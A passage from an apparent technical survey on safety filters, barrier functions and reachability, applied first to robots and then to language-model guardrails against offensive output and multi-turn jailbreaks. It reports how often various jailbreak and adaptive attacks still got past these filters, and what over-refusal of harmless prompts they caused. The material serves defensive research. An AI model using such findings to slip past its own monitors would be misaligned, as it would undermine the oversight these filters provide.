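MPC-DeepReach had the fewest false-safe states in both systems, but it got the shape of the boundary wrong on most slices, and on nine of them it found no boundary. Random sampling barely detects such errors, because halving the range of each of 40 variables gives 2⁴⁰ boxes, about a million times the number of samples. A safety filter is more likely to encounter them, because a nominal controller that keeps pushing against a limit brings the system to the boundary and holds it there.

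Lee and colleagues prove that their numerical scheme converges to V as its steps shrink. The proof covers the exact scheme. Extending it to the trained network would require a bound on the network's error at every state.

Results also depend heavily on the surroundings. *Reliable Conditioned Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability via Subsolution Learning on Exact Local Windows* (2026) simulated a ten-variable quadrotor flying among spheres, a problem it describes as infeasible to solve on a grid. When the quadrotor started from states that the networks classified as safe, it collided in 0.10% to 13.2% of runs with DeepReach, depending on the setting, and in 0.004% to 0.16% with the paper's own method. With densely packed spheres, though, the paper's method recognised only 79% of the reference safe set.

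### Proving that a neural barrier is valid

Before a trained network can serve as a certificate, a verifier has to check the states between the samples. *Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation* (Vertovec, Mathiesen and colleagues, 2025) divides the state space into small regions. For each region, it computes linear functions that bound the network's output, its gradient and the dynamics from above and below. If the CBF condition holds even for the least favourable combination of these bounds, it holds everywhere in the region. If it fails even for the most favourable combination, the network is not a valid CBF. Otherwise, the verifier splits the region in two and checks each half.

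This bound propagation method proved all six test networks valid, for systems with two to four state variables. Five of the proofs took between 2 and 145 seconds. The sixth took 36 minutes and required examining three million regions. The SMT solver dReal, run on four of the networks for comparison, verified two in 11 and 30 minutes and ran out of time on the other two. Bound propagation verified the same two in 2 and 6 seconds.

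Cutting regions into smaller ones takes much more computation as the number of variables grows. Halving every side of a box gives 16 smaller boxes for four variables and 1,024 for ten. *Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks* (2026) uses a similar verifier for stability and notes that verification can eventually become intractable. For systems with random disturbances, *Training with Hard Constraints* (2026) outperformed earlier methods but reached only five variables.

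Kranzlmüller and colleagues combine training and proof. They pass whole sets of states through the network and compute guaranteed bounds on the results. The training loss measures how badly these bounds violate the conditions for a barrier certificate, so a loss of zero proves that the certificate is valid. The method succeeded on all 13 of their test systems, which had two to nine variables and no control input. A nine-variable system took 1.1 seconds on average, but a two-variable system with exponential terms took 19 seconds. The complexity of the dynamics can therefore matter more than the number of variables, at least for small systems.

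### How many samples are necessary

Checking polynomials is NP-hard and exact losing sets for general hybrid systems are undecidable, which already limits how far a better algorithm could avoid the exponential growth. *On the Limits of Sampling-Based Reachability* (Liu, Tabbara and colleagues, 2026) adds a result on how many simulations an engineer needs to map the states that a system can reach at time T.

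Their theorem covers systems ẋ = F(x) without inputs, where F is Lipschitz with constant L. The engineer draws starting states independently at random, observes where each trajectory ends, and wants a map of the reachable set that is nowhere wrong by more than a distance r. With fewer than

½·(e^(LT)·R/(2r))ⁿ·ln(1/(2δ))

samples, every possible method fails with probability greater than δ on at least one system in the class. Here n is the number of state variables, R is the radius of a ball with the same volume as the set of starting states, and e^(LT) is the most by which the distance between two trajectories can grow.

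If distances can double, r is a tenth of R, and δ is 5%, the expression is about 1.15·10ⁿ, or 115 samples for two state variables, 1.15 million for six and 11.5 billion for ten. Doubling the horizon lets distances grow fourfold, so 10ⁿ becomes 20ⁿ.

The theorem does not apply if the engineer chooses each new starting state based on earlier results. Liu and colleagues did this with a simulated robot arm and needed fewer samples, but the number still rose steeply with the dimension. The theorem also concerns the worst system in a broad class, so methods that exploit a particular system's structure could be faster.

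### Monotone systems

One such structure has led to proofs for systems with thousands of variables. A system is *monotone* if raising any state variable or input never lowers any state variable at the next step. The car is monotone when its state variables are its speed and its position along the road to the wall. If two drivers brake equally hard, the car that starts closer to the wall and faster never falls behind the other. One calculation therefore covers many states. A car 60 m from the wall at 30 m/s can stop in time, so every car that is farther away and slower can too.

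Alavi, Zamani and Jafarpour (2026), in *Scalable Neural Safety Certification via Monotonicity*, study monotone systems in which raising any variable of a failure state gives another failure state. They prove that such a system is safe exactly when it has a monotone barrier certificate. To verify the rate condition on a whole box of states in n variables, they need to check only two of its 2ⁿ corners, the lowest and the highest.

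They proved that traffic density never exceeds a given level in any segment of a 1,000-segment motorway model, as long as the inflow stays within its limits. Training the certificate took nine minutes. Their largest example, a network of 13,659 oscillators connected like a power grid, took 13 minutes and 13,666 simulator queries. Two general-purpose methods that did not use monotonicity solved a two-variable population model but failed to solve the three-variable version within 12 hours.

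These figures do not apply to most robots. Every oscillator had its own input, which makes a network much easier to control, and the number of queries grows in proportion to the number of variables only if the number of boxes stays fixed. The condition on the failure set also excludes a pillar in the middle of a room, because a robot that moves far enough in any direction is past it. Alavi and colleagues note that one can embed any system in a larger monotone one. The larger system tracks upper and lower bounds on the original variables, but these can drift so far apart that they are useless for a proof.

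### Splitting a system into parts

A change of coordinates can reduce the number of state variables without losing information about safety. Two robots that each have a position in the plane and a heading have six state variables in total, but whether they collide depends on only three, the position and heading of one robot relative to the other. Derajić points out that the collision states then form a fixed region around the origin, so an engineer can compute the safe set once and reuse it.

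Other systems split into independent parts. A drone in a rectangular room, for example, has a position and a speed along each of three axes. If each axis has its own thrusters, the drone is safe exactly when it can stop before the walls along every axis. The safe set can then be computed on three grids of 10⁴ points each instead of one grid of 10¹² points.

This argument fails when the axes share an input. Suppose the drone has one source of thrust, which can decelerate it by 8 m/s² in total, and it flies diagonally into a corner at 20 m/s along each of two axes. Considered separately, each axis needs 25 m to stop, so the two calculations classify the drone as safe at 30 m from both walls. But when it brakes along both axes at once, it can decelerate at only 8/√2 ≈ 5.7 m/s² along each, so it needs 35 m and crashes. Reserving 5.7 m/s² for each axis makes the separate calculations valid again,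 but the drone must then start braking at 35 m even when it flies straight at one wall and could stop in 25 m.

Controllers that take turns can fail in a similar way. Suppose one controller is safe on dry roads and another on wet roads, and the road becomes wet when the car is 28 m from the wall at 20 m/s. The car is still inside the first controller's safe set but already outside the second's, so the second takes over too late to stop it before the wall. *Representing Differential Inclusions as Monads* (Ahmad and Leahy, 2026) proves that a sequence of controllers is safe if all of them keep the system in one common set, such as the intersection of their safe sets. The paper models the alternative, in which each controller enforces only its own barrier, as an independent risk at every handover. If each handover fails 5% of the time, a six-phase task with five handovers fails 23% of the time.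 In the paper's 3,000 random test problems, enforcing all the barriers at once in a single quadratic program worked less well as the number of barriers grew, because the barriers conflicted.

### Describing a large system by a few summary variables

If a system does not split into smaller subsystems, an engineer can try to describe it by a few summary variables and compute the safe set for those. Let s = φ(x) be the summary of the full state x. A small model over these summaries gives, for each s and input u, the set of summaries that may come next. The model is a *sound abstraction* if it allows the step from φ(x) to φ(x⁺) whenever the real system can move from x to x⁺ under input u, and if the summary of every real failure state counts as failure.

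A safety guarantee proved for a sound abstraction also holds for the real system. If a controller that uses only the summary s keeps the small model in a safe set S under every allowed step, it also keeps the real system's summary in S, because the real system's next summary is always among those the small model allows. No failure state has a summary in S, so the real system never reaches one. The small model may allow steps that the real system would never take, which makes the safe set smaller but leaves the guarantee valid.

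A poorly chosen summary can hide whether a system can recover. Suppose ten warehouse robots each need a charge of 10% to drive to a charger, normal operation requires all ten to be working, and the summary is their average charge. If every robot has 50%, the average is 50% and all of them can recharge. The average is also 50% if five robots have 100% and five have run flat on the warehouse floor, but the flat robots can't reach a charger. Only the first state is recoverable, even though no robot has collided with anything in either.

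A sound model of the average has to allow for both cases, so it cannot classify 50% as recoverable. Nine full robots and one with slightly less than 10% have an average just under 91%, so only averages of 91% or more guarantee that every robot can reach a charger. The lowest charge in the fleet is a much better summary, because the fleet is recoverable whenever that charge is at least 10%. It is also easy to model, because if no robot uses more than 1% per minute, the lowest charge falls by at most 1% per minute, however many robots there are.

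Even the lowest charge in the fleet is an inadequate summary if there is only one charger. A fleet of ten robots can recover when one has 10% charge and the others are full. If all ten have 10%, they arrive at the charger together with empty batteries, and nine of them can't move into place when their turn comes. The lowest charge is 10% in both cases. An engineer has to know which details of the full system affect recovery before choosing a good summary.

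Soundness is a claim about every state of the large system, so proving it can be as hard as the original problem. The proof is easy for the lowest charge because one short argument covers any number of robots. For walking robots, engineers rely more on experience. Ahmad and Leahy use a model with three variables, the robot's two position coordinates in the plane and its heading. They cite earlier work in which this model captured the safety-relevant motion of a four-legged robot with 18 degrees of freedom. A full description would need 36 variables, a position and a velocity for each degree of freedom. The small model is sound only while the legs carry out the commanded motion within a known error, which they may not do on a slippery ramp.

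## Learned safe sets for robots with cameras and for language models

Suppose a robot arm must lift an open bag of sweets without spilling them. Its camera delivers thousands of pixel values, and there is no formula for determining from them whether the sweets are about to fall out. A neural network can compress each image into a shorter list of numbers, called a *latent state*, and learn how that list changes after each action. The latent state replaces the hand-picked summary s = φ(x), and the safe set becomes a set of latent states. The same approach works on text, so researchers have also applied it to language models. None of the systems described below comes with a proof that the learned summary is a sound abstraction of the real system.

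### From images to a safety filter

Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025), in *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, set out a recipe that later systems follow in some form:

1. Train a *world model* on recordings of the robot. An encoder turns the camera image and the robot's own sensor readings into a latent state z, and a second network predicts the next latent state from z and the action.
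2. Train a classifier ℓ(z) on examples of safe and failed states. It is positive for safe latent states and negative for failures, so it replaces the margin l(x).
3. Learn a value function V(z) by reinforcement learning on trajectories that the world model simulates. The real robot doesn't have to fail during this step.
4. At run time, predict the latent state that the proposed action leads to. If V is positive there, pass the action on. Otherwise, replace it with the action that has the highest V.

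The third step solves a modified Bellman equation,

V(z) = (1 − γ)·ℓ(z) + γ·min{ ℓ(z), max over a of E[V(z⁺)] },

where γ is a discount factor just below 1 and E averages over the next latent states that the world model considers possible. With γ = 1 and a single possible next state, this is the equation for the safety value function. Discounting removes that equation's spurious solutions, but it also gives distant failures less weight. Suppose ℓ is 1 until an unavoidable failure and −1 from then on. Then V = 1 − 2γᵏ at k steps before the failure. With γ = 0.99, V is positive from 69 steps away, so the filter accepts a state from which failure is certain.

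A filter that uses the expected value can also accept a dangerous action. An action that leads to V = 1 with 90% probability and to V = −1 with 10% probability has an expected value of 0.8, so it passes the filter, although a worst-case analysis would reject it.

Nakamura and colleagues first tested the method on a simulated car that had to avoid a round obstacle. The car has only three state variables, so a grid computation gives the true unsafe set for comparison. The learned filter received images and the car's heading and encoded them in 544 numbers. It classified states as safe or unsafe with an F1 score of 0.984, where 1 means no false alarms and no missed dangers.

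Nakamura and colleagues then used the filter on a real Franka arm lifting an open bag of Skittles. A person steering the arm by remote control could grasp, move and pull the bag freely, and the filter corrected motions that would have spilled the sweets. It also worked with bag colours and backgrounds missing from the training data. They report 63.6% fewer failures when the filter was applied to a policy trained by imitation. They caution that even an exact solution for V would assure safety only with respect to the data used to train the world model and the classifier.

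### Avoiding states unlike the training data

World models can make badly wrong predictions outside their training data. In *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025) trained a world model on recordings in which a car never entered a forbidden region. When the model simulated driving into that region, the simulated car jumped to a safe place. A value function learned from such simulations would rate driving into the region as safe.

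Their remedy is to count unfamiliar transitions as failures. They train several networks to predict the next latent state and compute a number u that measures how much the predictions disagree, after removing the randomness that all the networks expect. The margin becomes

min{ ℓ(z), κ(ε − u) },

with κ > 0, which is negative if the classifier reports a failure or if u exceeds a threshold ε. The value function then steers the robot away from both kinds of state, and from states that lead to them.

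Conformal prediction on held-out recordings sets the threshold ε. This guarantees that most familiar trajectories stay mostly below ε, which limits false alarms. It does not bound how often the networks agree on a wrong prediction.

In simulation, a robot arm had to pull the middle block out of a stack of three without toppling the top one. Seo and colleagues ran each filter from 1,000 random starting conditions:

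| Filter | Success | Failure | Unfinished | Share of actions filtered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58% | 41% | 1% | 0% |
| Latent filter | 68% | 30% | 1% | 7% |
| Latent filter that avoids unfamiliar states | 72% | 20% | 8% | 38% |

The third filter halved the failures of the unfiltered policy but still failed in one run out of five. It also intervened about five times as often as the ordinary latent filter.

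In a hardware experiment, a Franka arm played Jenga, pulling blocks from a wooden tower without trying to bring it down. The training data contained 720 recordings, including 90 failures. Seo and colleagues replayed 50 action sequences that had made the tower collapse, and fewer ended in collapse with the uncertainty-aware filter than with the ordinary one. They state that their statistical assurance covers only the detector of unfamiliar transitions, not the whole filter.

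Other groups have extended the idea. *When World Models Lie* (2026) compares each predicted latent state with the one obtained from the next camera image. The size of recent errors determines a set of plausible latent states, and the filter uses the lowest V in that set. *Latent Safety Filtering for Humanoid Locomotion Using Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (2026) runs a latent filter on a Unitree G1 humanoid that must avoid obstacles. The survey *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* (2026) calls such filters "indispensable empirical safeguards even without strict analytic guarantees".

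### Different states with the same latent state

Suppose the car approaching a wall has a camera and encodes one photograph at a time into a latent state. At 20 m from the wall, the photograph looks the same at 10 m/s as at 20 m/s. The slower car needs 6.25 m to stop and has a margin of h = 13.75 m. The faster car has h = −5 m and can't avoid the crash. Any filter that uses only this latent state has to treat both cars alike, so it either lets the faster one crash or stops the slower one far too early.

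Mootz, Amani and Akhavian (2026) explain in *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* that a proof about latent states would need two safety margins to carry over to real ones. The first covers errors in the latent dynamics. The second covers the largest drop in safety between a reference state and any other reachable state with the same latent state. For the two cars, with the slower one as the reference, the second margin is 13.75 − (−5) = 18.75 m. Computing either margin requires the true state, which the designers of a latent filter usually don't have.

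They therefore propose a measure that needs only recorded, labeled transitions. It groups similar latent states and actions into cells, and the *overlap* is the share of safe transitions whose cell also contains a hazard. If a cell holds 99 safe transitions and one hazard, a filter that makes one decision per cell must refuse all 100 to exclude the hazard. The overlap is the smallest share of safe transitions that such a filter can refuse while accepting no recorded hazard.

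In a visual navigation task, Mootz and colleagues compared three places to use the safety labels: in a classifier on top of a finished world model, in the training of the world model itself, and in a separate encoder beside it. The separate encoder had the lowest overlap, rejected the fewest safe actions and let the robot reach the most goals. An encoder trained only to predict the next latent state may discard details that matter for safety. A separate encoder can recover those details from the image, but only if the camera recorded them.

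All three filters had the same statistical guarantee. Each accepts a new hazard with probability at most δ if at least 1/δ − 1 recorded hazards are held out for calibration and the new hazard is exchangeable with them. A limit of 1% therefore requires 99 hazards. The 90 failures in the Jenga data could support a limit of 1.1% at best, and only if none of them were used for training. The bound covers only one step and assumes that the backup policy keeps the system recoverable.

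### ReGuard: text in place of camera images

Pandya, Bland and colleagues (2025), in *From Refusal to Recovery*, applied the recipe to language-model agents. Their filter, ReGuard, is a small language model (Llama-3.2-1B) fine-tuned to estimate the safety value of each possible action and to choose a replacement when the proposed action is unsafe. The latent state is an encoding of the text that describes the situation. A simulator provides the dynamics, and the control input is the agent's output, such as a steering choice or a click.

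The safety label depends on what the action leads to in the simulator. In the driving task, a car moves at constant speed past two round obstacles, and the agent repeatedly chooses to steer left, go straight or steer right. The margin is the distance to the nearest obstacle or road edge. The text lists the car's position and heading and the distances to the obstacles, so it contains the whole physical state.

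ReGuard failed in 18.8% of runs when it chose the actions. A filter trained by the same method, but given the true state as three numbers, failed in 13.2%. GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, which had no training for the task, failed in 59.4%. ReGuard, which learned from text, took 66 hours to train on one graphics card, while the filter with the true state took one hour.

Pandya and colleagues also checked whether ReGuard classified individual actions correctly, by letting each action happen and then handing control to ReGuard's fallback policy. ReGuard accepted 99% of the actions from which the fallback could keep the car safe, but it also accepted 44% of the actions from which the fallback failed (a true-negative rate of 0.56). These false acceptances would invalidate an invariance proof, which requires a safe action to remain after every action the filter accepts.

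In the second task, an agent has to bring a shopping cart below $50 by removing at most five items. ReGuard succeeded with seven of the eight starting carts, compared with five for the model it was built from. GPT-4o also solved seven, without special training. The envelope in this task is simple enough to write down exactly. With n removals left, a cart is recoverable if removing its n most expensive items would bring the total below $50. The experiment shows that a small model can learn such a rule from a web page, but a few lines of code would enforce it without error.

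In a third task, ReGuard gives verbal advice to a simulated driver, played by a second language model, who controls the car. Its advice cut failures from 54.7% to 25.4%. With a driver who listened only to urgent advice, failures fell from 67.8% to 57.1%. ReGuard's prompt already contained the correct steering choice, so the test mainly measured whether it could persuade the driver. Even a correct value function would not guarantee safety in this task, because the driver may ignore the advice.

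### BRT-Align: forecasting offensive text

A language model writes one *token*, a word or part of a word, at a time, so one can treat text generation as a dynamical system that moves one step per token. *Preemptive Detection and Steering of LLM Misalignment via Latent Reachability* (Karnik and Bansal, 2025) uses this approach in BRT-Align, a system named after the backward reachable tube, the set of states that lead to failure.

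The model's *key-value cache* is an exact state. It stores intermediate results for every earlier token, which the model uses to compute the next one. The cache grows with the text, so Karnik and Bansal drop it and keep only the latest token's embedding z, a list of numbers taken from layer 20 of the network. They also assume that the model always picks the most likely token, and write the dynamics as z⁺ = f(z + u), where z⁺ is the next embedding and the input u is a small change to the current one. This is an approximation because the next embedding also depends on the cache, so two texts with the same z can continue differently.

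The failure label comes from an offensive-language classifier trained on about 58 million tweets. The margin is 0.5 minus the classifier's probability that the text so far is offensive. A network then learns V(z), the smallest margin the text will reach if nobody intervenes.

That last condition changes the meaning of V. For the car, the corresponding value would be negative whenever the driver is heading for the wall without braking, even from a kilometre away. A negative V in BRT-Align predicts offensive text but doesn't show that it has become unavoidable. To steer the model, BRT-Align samples small changes to the embedding and applies the one with the highest V. But V describes text that continues without steering, so a high value doesn't prove that the steered text will stay inoffensive.

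V predicts offensive completions fairly well. For Llama2-7b, the monitor flagged 98.5% of the completions that the classifier rated offensive and passed 75.0% of the others. On its own, the model produced offensive completions 4% to 14% of the time, depending on the dataset. If 10% of completions were offensive, about 70% of the alarms would be false. Across five language models, the monitor raised the alarm 7 to 10 tokens ahead on average.

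Karnik and Bansal tested the steering on prompts that had led to offensive replies. It made 54% to 85% of the replies inoffensive, depending on the language model, compared with 12% to 48% for the two earlier steering methods they tested. The replies also became less coherent, and one included the phrase "in the shoes of a 5000mm snowstorm". The classifier that supplied the training labels also scored the results, so the percentages measure how well the method satisfies that classifier. Karnik and Bansal list misinformation and encouragement of self-harm among the harms the method does not cover.

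### A barrier function for conversations

Some attackers spread a harmful request over several messages, each of which looks innocent. Hu, Robey and Liu (2026), in *Steering Dialogue Dynamics for Robustness against Multi-turn Jailbreaking Attacks*, therefore take one step per exchange instead of one per token. A standard language tool turns each message into a list of numbers, and a network learns a state x of 768 numbers that it updates after every user message q:

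x⁺ = f(x, q).

Hu and colleagues call the user's message the control input. In the terminology used here it is a disturbance, because the filter doesn't choose the message, only whether to pass it on.

GPT-4o supplied the safety labels by scoring every reply from 1 to 5 for harmfulness. From these scores, a second network learns a margin m(x, q), which is positive if the message q is likely to get a safe reply in state x. The original paper uses the opposite sign. The barrier function is the margin for the worst message that could reasonably come next, minus a threshold η:

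h(x) = min over q of m(x, q) − η.

Under the invariance theorem, no reply will be harmful if h is positive at every turn and remains positive after every reasonable message. Nobody can list all reasonable messages, so Hu and colleagues train on recorded attacks and assume that each recorded message was the worst one for both the current turn and the next. At run time, the filter evaluates m only for the message the user sent, without searching for the worst one, and blocks the message if the margin is too small.

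Training for invariance still reduced attack success. With GPT-3.5-turbo as the protected model and η = 0, one type of attack succeeded 38.5% of the time when the training objective covered only the current turn, and 13.5% of the time when it also required safety at the next turn. For another type of attack, the rate fell only from 70.5% to 65.5%.

Hu and colleagues trained the filter on conversations with GPT-3.5-turbo and used it with other models. With η = 0.001, the success rates of three types of attack on GPT-4o fell from 60.0% to 3.5%, from 56.5% to 26.0% and from 72.5% to 32.5%. The loss in usefulness varied by test. GPT-4o's score for multi-turn conversations fell from 9.35 to 8.77 out of 10, but Llama-3-8b's accuracy on MMLU, a set of general-knowledge questions, fell from 66.0% to 46.7% because the filter blocked many harmless questions without context. With η = 0, the accuracy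 was 64.5%, but between 12% and 36% of attacks succeeded.

Miah, Anika and colleagues (2026), in *TRACE*, have since tested the dialogue barrier independently, as one of several rivals to their own defence. Across seven types of attack on Llama-3.1-8B, the average success rate was 74.9% without a defence and 50.6% with the dialogue barrier. With the barrier, rates ranged from 7.5% for two types of attack to 87.4% for another. Hu and colleagues had measured 12% to 28% for one of the seven types on other language models at η = 0.001, but in *TRACE* it succeeded 60.0% of the time. With the barrier, the model still fully answered 87.5% of sensitive but harmless requests, compared with 93.0% without it.

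Miah and colleagues had an interest in showing that their own defence, which averaged 14.5%, was better. Even so, a range of 7.5% to 87.4% is hard to reconcile with the assumption that the recorded messages were the worst possible.

### BarrierSteer: a state that can move in any direction

Tran, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *Barrier Steering*, come closest to the standard CBF filter. Their system, BarrierSteer, takes as its state the *hidden state* z, the numbers that layer 20 of a language model computes for the current token. The input u is the change in z from one token to the next, so the assumed dynamics are simply

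ż = u.

At each token where the barrier condition would fail, BarrierSteer replaces the model's own change in z with the closest change that satisfies

∇h(z)·u ≥ −αh(z),

where α is a positive constant. It then lets the language model continue from the corrected hidden state.

These dynamics make one of the hardest conditions of the theory trivial to satisfy. A car's brakes cannot directly change its distance from the wall, so h = d is not a valid barrier for it. A BarrierSteer input can move z in any direction by any amount, so u = −αh∇h/‖∇h‖² satisfies the condition wherever the gradient is non-zero. Every smooth function with a non-zero gradient is therefore a valid CBF, including one that separates French text from English. Safety depends on whether the learned h separates harmful text from harmless text, and its validity as a CBF is no evidence that it does.

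The labels for learning h apply to whole replies, so the hidden states for every token in a harmful reply count as unsafe, including those for an innocuous opening word. Designers can train separate barriers for different kinds of harm and merge them into one smooth function that never exceeds the smallest barrier. If the merged function is non-negative, all the barriers are too.

Tran and colleagues prove that the merged safe set is locally invariant under the assumed dynamics, ż = u. In a real language model, the later layers turn the corrected hidden state into a token, and the network then computes the next hidden state from the text and its cache, so ż = u is at best an approximation for one token. If z starts outside the set, as it may after a harmful prompt, the theorem guarantees only that the violation shrinks at a rate set by α. At α = 0.01, their usual setting, that rate is about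 1% per token.

The measured effect was much larger than this slow recovery suggests. Tran and colleagues trained the barriers on 320 harmful behaviours and tested them on 80 others. Nine types of attack appeared in both training and testing, and a tenth, which adapts to the defended model, appeared only in testing.

| Language model | Success of nine familiar attacks | Success of adaptive attack | Harmless prompts refused |
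|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 19.5% → 0.0% | 70% → 53% | 28.0% → 32.0% |
| Ministral-8B | 51.2% → 0.8% | 74% → 20% | 20.4% → 21.0% |
| Llama2-7B | 6.1% → 1.3% | 72% → 2% | 41.6% → 43.4% |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 23.9% → 0.7% | 62% → 25% | 27.6% → 29.4% |

The filter stopped almost all of the familiar attacks, but more than half of the adaptive attacks on Gemma still succeeded. General knowledge scores barely changed, and Tran and colleagues describe usefulness as preserved overall, but Qwen2-1.5B's accuracy on school mathematics problems fell from 24.9% to 13.0%.

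A larger α makes the filter stricter. For Qwen2-1.5B, raising α from 0.01 to 1 reduced the adaptive attack's success rate from 25% to 3%, but the model then refused 77% of harmless prompts, and its general knowledge score fell from 55.7% to 37.8%. The correction takes only 2.4 milliseconds per steered token because the quadratic program has a closed-form solution.

### Which premises hold

The table compares the four language-model systems by the premises of the invariance theorem.

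| Premise | ReGuard | BRT-Align | Dialogue barrier | BarrierSteer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The state determines what can happen next | Yes in driving and shopping, where the text lists the relevant variables | No, it omits the cache | Unproven for the 768 learned numbers | No, it covers one layer at one token |
| The dynamics are correct | Yes, if the simulator is | No, they omit the cache | Learned, with no bound on the error | Assumed, for one token at a time |
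| The safe set contains no failures | Unproven for the learned V, though the simulator labels failures exactly | Only if V and the offensiveness classifier are right | Only if the learned margin and GPT-4o's scores are right | Only if the barrier and the labels are right |
| Some available input keeps the state in the set | Unproven, and the fallback often fails | Unproven, since V ignores steering | Yes, blocking the message, if that leaves the state unchanged | Yes under ż = u, where ∇h is non-zero |
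| The system starts in the set | Depends on the starting position or cart | Depends on the prompt | Only if no first message can succeed | Depends on the prompt |

ReGuard meets the first two premises because its tasks have few variables and an exact simulator. For the driving task, an engineer could compute the safe set on a grid. An agent that works on the open internet has neither advantage, and Pandya and colleagues list the lack of reliable simulators as a limitation.

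BarrierSteer and the dialogue barrier meet the fourth premise because a program can overwrite a hidden state or withhold a message. This premise is often the hardest for a physical machine to meet. The weak point of both methods is the safe set, which they learn from labels produced by another language model or a classifier. Those labels may be wrong. A separate problem is whether anyone can specify harm precisely enough for such labels.

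### The case against flag-and-block guardrails

Most guardrails for language models classify a prompt or an output and block it if it looks harmful. Pandya and colleagues object that this method evaluates the text instead of its consequences, and that refusing to act can itself cause harm. For example, an agent that stops steering a moving car may cause a crash.

To test this, they trained a conventional guardrail for the driving task. It used the same base model as ReGuard but learned only whether the next action would cause an immediate failure. It had the lowest failure rate because the simulation ended whenever it raised an alarm, but the car reached its goal no more often than without a guardrail. Adding a recovery policy hardly helped, because the alarm often came when a crash was already unavoidable. The guardrail had learned to recognise the failure set rather than the edge of the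 viability kernel, which a filter has to recognise. ReGuard had the highest success rate with all three driving agents tested, without retraining for each.

BarrierSteer provides related evidence for text. Tran and colleagues used the same learned barrier to detect unsafe hidden states, but pushed z in a fixed direction instead of solving for the smallest correction. This reduced successful attacks much less than the smallest correction did, so the improvement came from the correction as well as the detection.

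The argument is weaker for a chatbot that only answers questions. If it stops writing, it produces no more harmful text, so blocking is usually an adequate fallback. Steering may give the user a more helpful reply, but safety doesn't require it. When a language model controls a vehicle or is halfway through a series of payments, stopping may be unsafe, so a fallback policy is necessary.

Empirically, filters that look ahead and correct actions did better than the tested guardrails that only block, but these results don't guarantee safety. Pandya and colleagues state that they offer no formal safety guarantee and that flag-and-block guardrails have none either. Tran and colleagues offer a guarantee that is conditional on the learned barriers, and they say that it applies to hidden states rather than to the text.

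Pandya and colleagues suggest that conformal prediction could provide a guarantee after training. As with the robots, this would limit the probability of error for situations like those in the calibration data. The limit assumes that new inputs are exchangeable with the calibration data, so it no longer applies when an attacker looks for inputs that the filter misjudges.

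## Which AI safety properties can be written as invariant sets

The filters for language models had to learn from labels what counts as failure, because nobody could write down a definition. Other failures of AI systems, such as exceeding a spending limit, can be defined in one line. But a guarantee requires more than a definition, and researchers trying to prove AI systems safe have had to work out what else is needed.

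### World model, specification and verifier

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) introduced the term "guaranteed safe AI" for approaches that give an AI system a quantitative safety guarantee built from three parts. The *world model* describes mathematically how the system's outputs affect the world. The *safety specification* defines which effects are acceptable. The *verifier* checks that the system meets the specification in the world model and produces a certificate that others can audit. The guarantee may be a proof or an upper bound on the probability of harm.

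In control theory, the dynamics f and the bounds on disturbances are the world model, and the failure set is the specification. With an invariant set, the world model has to be accurate only on that set, because the system never leaves it. The specification changes from a requirement on all future time to a condition on the present state and the next action. The verifier gets a certificate that it can check without trusting the AI.

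Dalrymple and colleagues rank specifications from level 0, which means having no specification, to level 7, which would encode everything people might want in every context. Level 3 covers hand-written rules for limited properties, and the envelopes for cars and aircraft also belong there.

### A safety filter for conversations

In *Human-AI Safety*, Bajcsy and Fisac (2024) propose using safety filters in conversations between people and AI systems. In their example, a child who is home alone asks a chatbot how to make popcorn. The instruction "Put a bowl in the microwave" is harmless in itself, but the child may pick a metal bowl. The chatbot has to specify a microwave-safe bowl before the child fetches one, just as a car has to brake before it reaches a wall.

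In Bajcsy and Fisac's model, the state is the AI's internal state z, such as an encoding of the conversation so far. The input is what the AI says or does next. The disturbance is the person's behaviour, and the AI must allow for everything the person might plausibly do. People's preferences are an objective, while their critical needs, such as avoiding injury or financial ruin, are constraints. The failure set contains every z in which the AI judges that a critical need may have been violated.

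Their theorem is the invariance theorem applied to this setting. If the conversation starts in a state that the filter accepts, z never enters the failure set, whatever the nominal policy proposes and whatever the person does within the assumed bounds. The proof holds only if the monitor correctly predicts whether the fallback policy will succeed.

The theorem covers only failures that the AI detects. If a remark hurts someone and the chatbot doesn't detect the harm, z stays outside the failure set. The equation for Bajcsy and Fisac's ideal filter also takes the worst case over the person's actions but an average over what the AI observes next, so it can allow a small chance of disaster. Bajcsy and Fisac expect only statistical assurances in the foreseeable future, because nobody can put clear limits on the errors of learned models.

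### Five premises

An invariant set can guarantee a property of an AI system if five premises hold:

- Failure is a set of states.
- The filter can measure the state, within a known error.
- Designers can bound the effects of the AI's actions.
- A safe fallback exists from every permitted state.
- Every action passes through the filter.

Some properties meet the first premise only if the state includes a record of past events. Marín and Chaudhary (2026), in *Governing What You Cannot Observe*, give the example of a $4,800 bank transfer, which is normal by itself, but five in a row to the same destination suggest that someone is splitting a large payment to avoid scrutiny. If the state includes a count of recent transfers, failure is a set of states.

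A requirement that something *eventually* happen needs a deadline before it can be written as an invariant set. Ray (2026), in *What Can Be Enforced?*, considers the rule that a confirmation must eventually follow every payment. No one can ever show that this rule has been broken, because the confirmation may still come. If the confirmation is due within 24 hours, the state can include a timer that shows when the rule has been broken.

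Memory doesn't help with *hyperproperties*, which are properties that compare several possible runs. Suppose a lender's AI must not treat applicants differently because of their sex. One can't tell from a single decision whether it did, because that depends on how it would have treated an otherwise identical applicant of a different sex. If the AI is a deterministic program, engineers can run a second copy with the applicant's sex changed and treat the two copies as one larger system. The failure states are then those in which the two copies make different decisions.

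This method fails when the comparison involves the outside world. *Safeguarded AI*, Ammann's programme plan for the British research funder ARIA, mentions specifications that limit the probability of a harmful outcome relative to what would have happened if the AI had done nothing. Nobody can observe what would have happened, so the comparison can only be made inside a model.

The table applies the premises to six properties, from easiest to hardest.

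| Property | Failure is a set of states | State measurable | Effects bounded | Safe fallback | All actions filtered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spending cap | Yes | Yes | Yes, if prices and output limits hold | Make no more calls | If all agents share one ledger |
| Safe operation of a grid or plant | Yes | Mostly | Within the physical model | Backup controller | If the AI has no other access |
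| No loss of protected data | Yes | Yes, by testing backups | Mostly | Keep the data | If the filter covers every way to destroy data |
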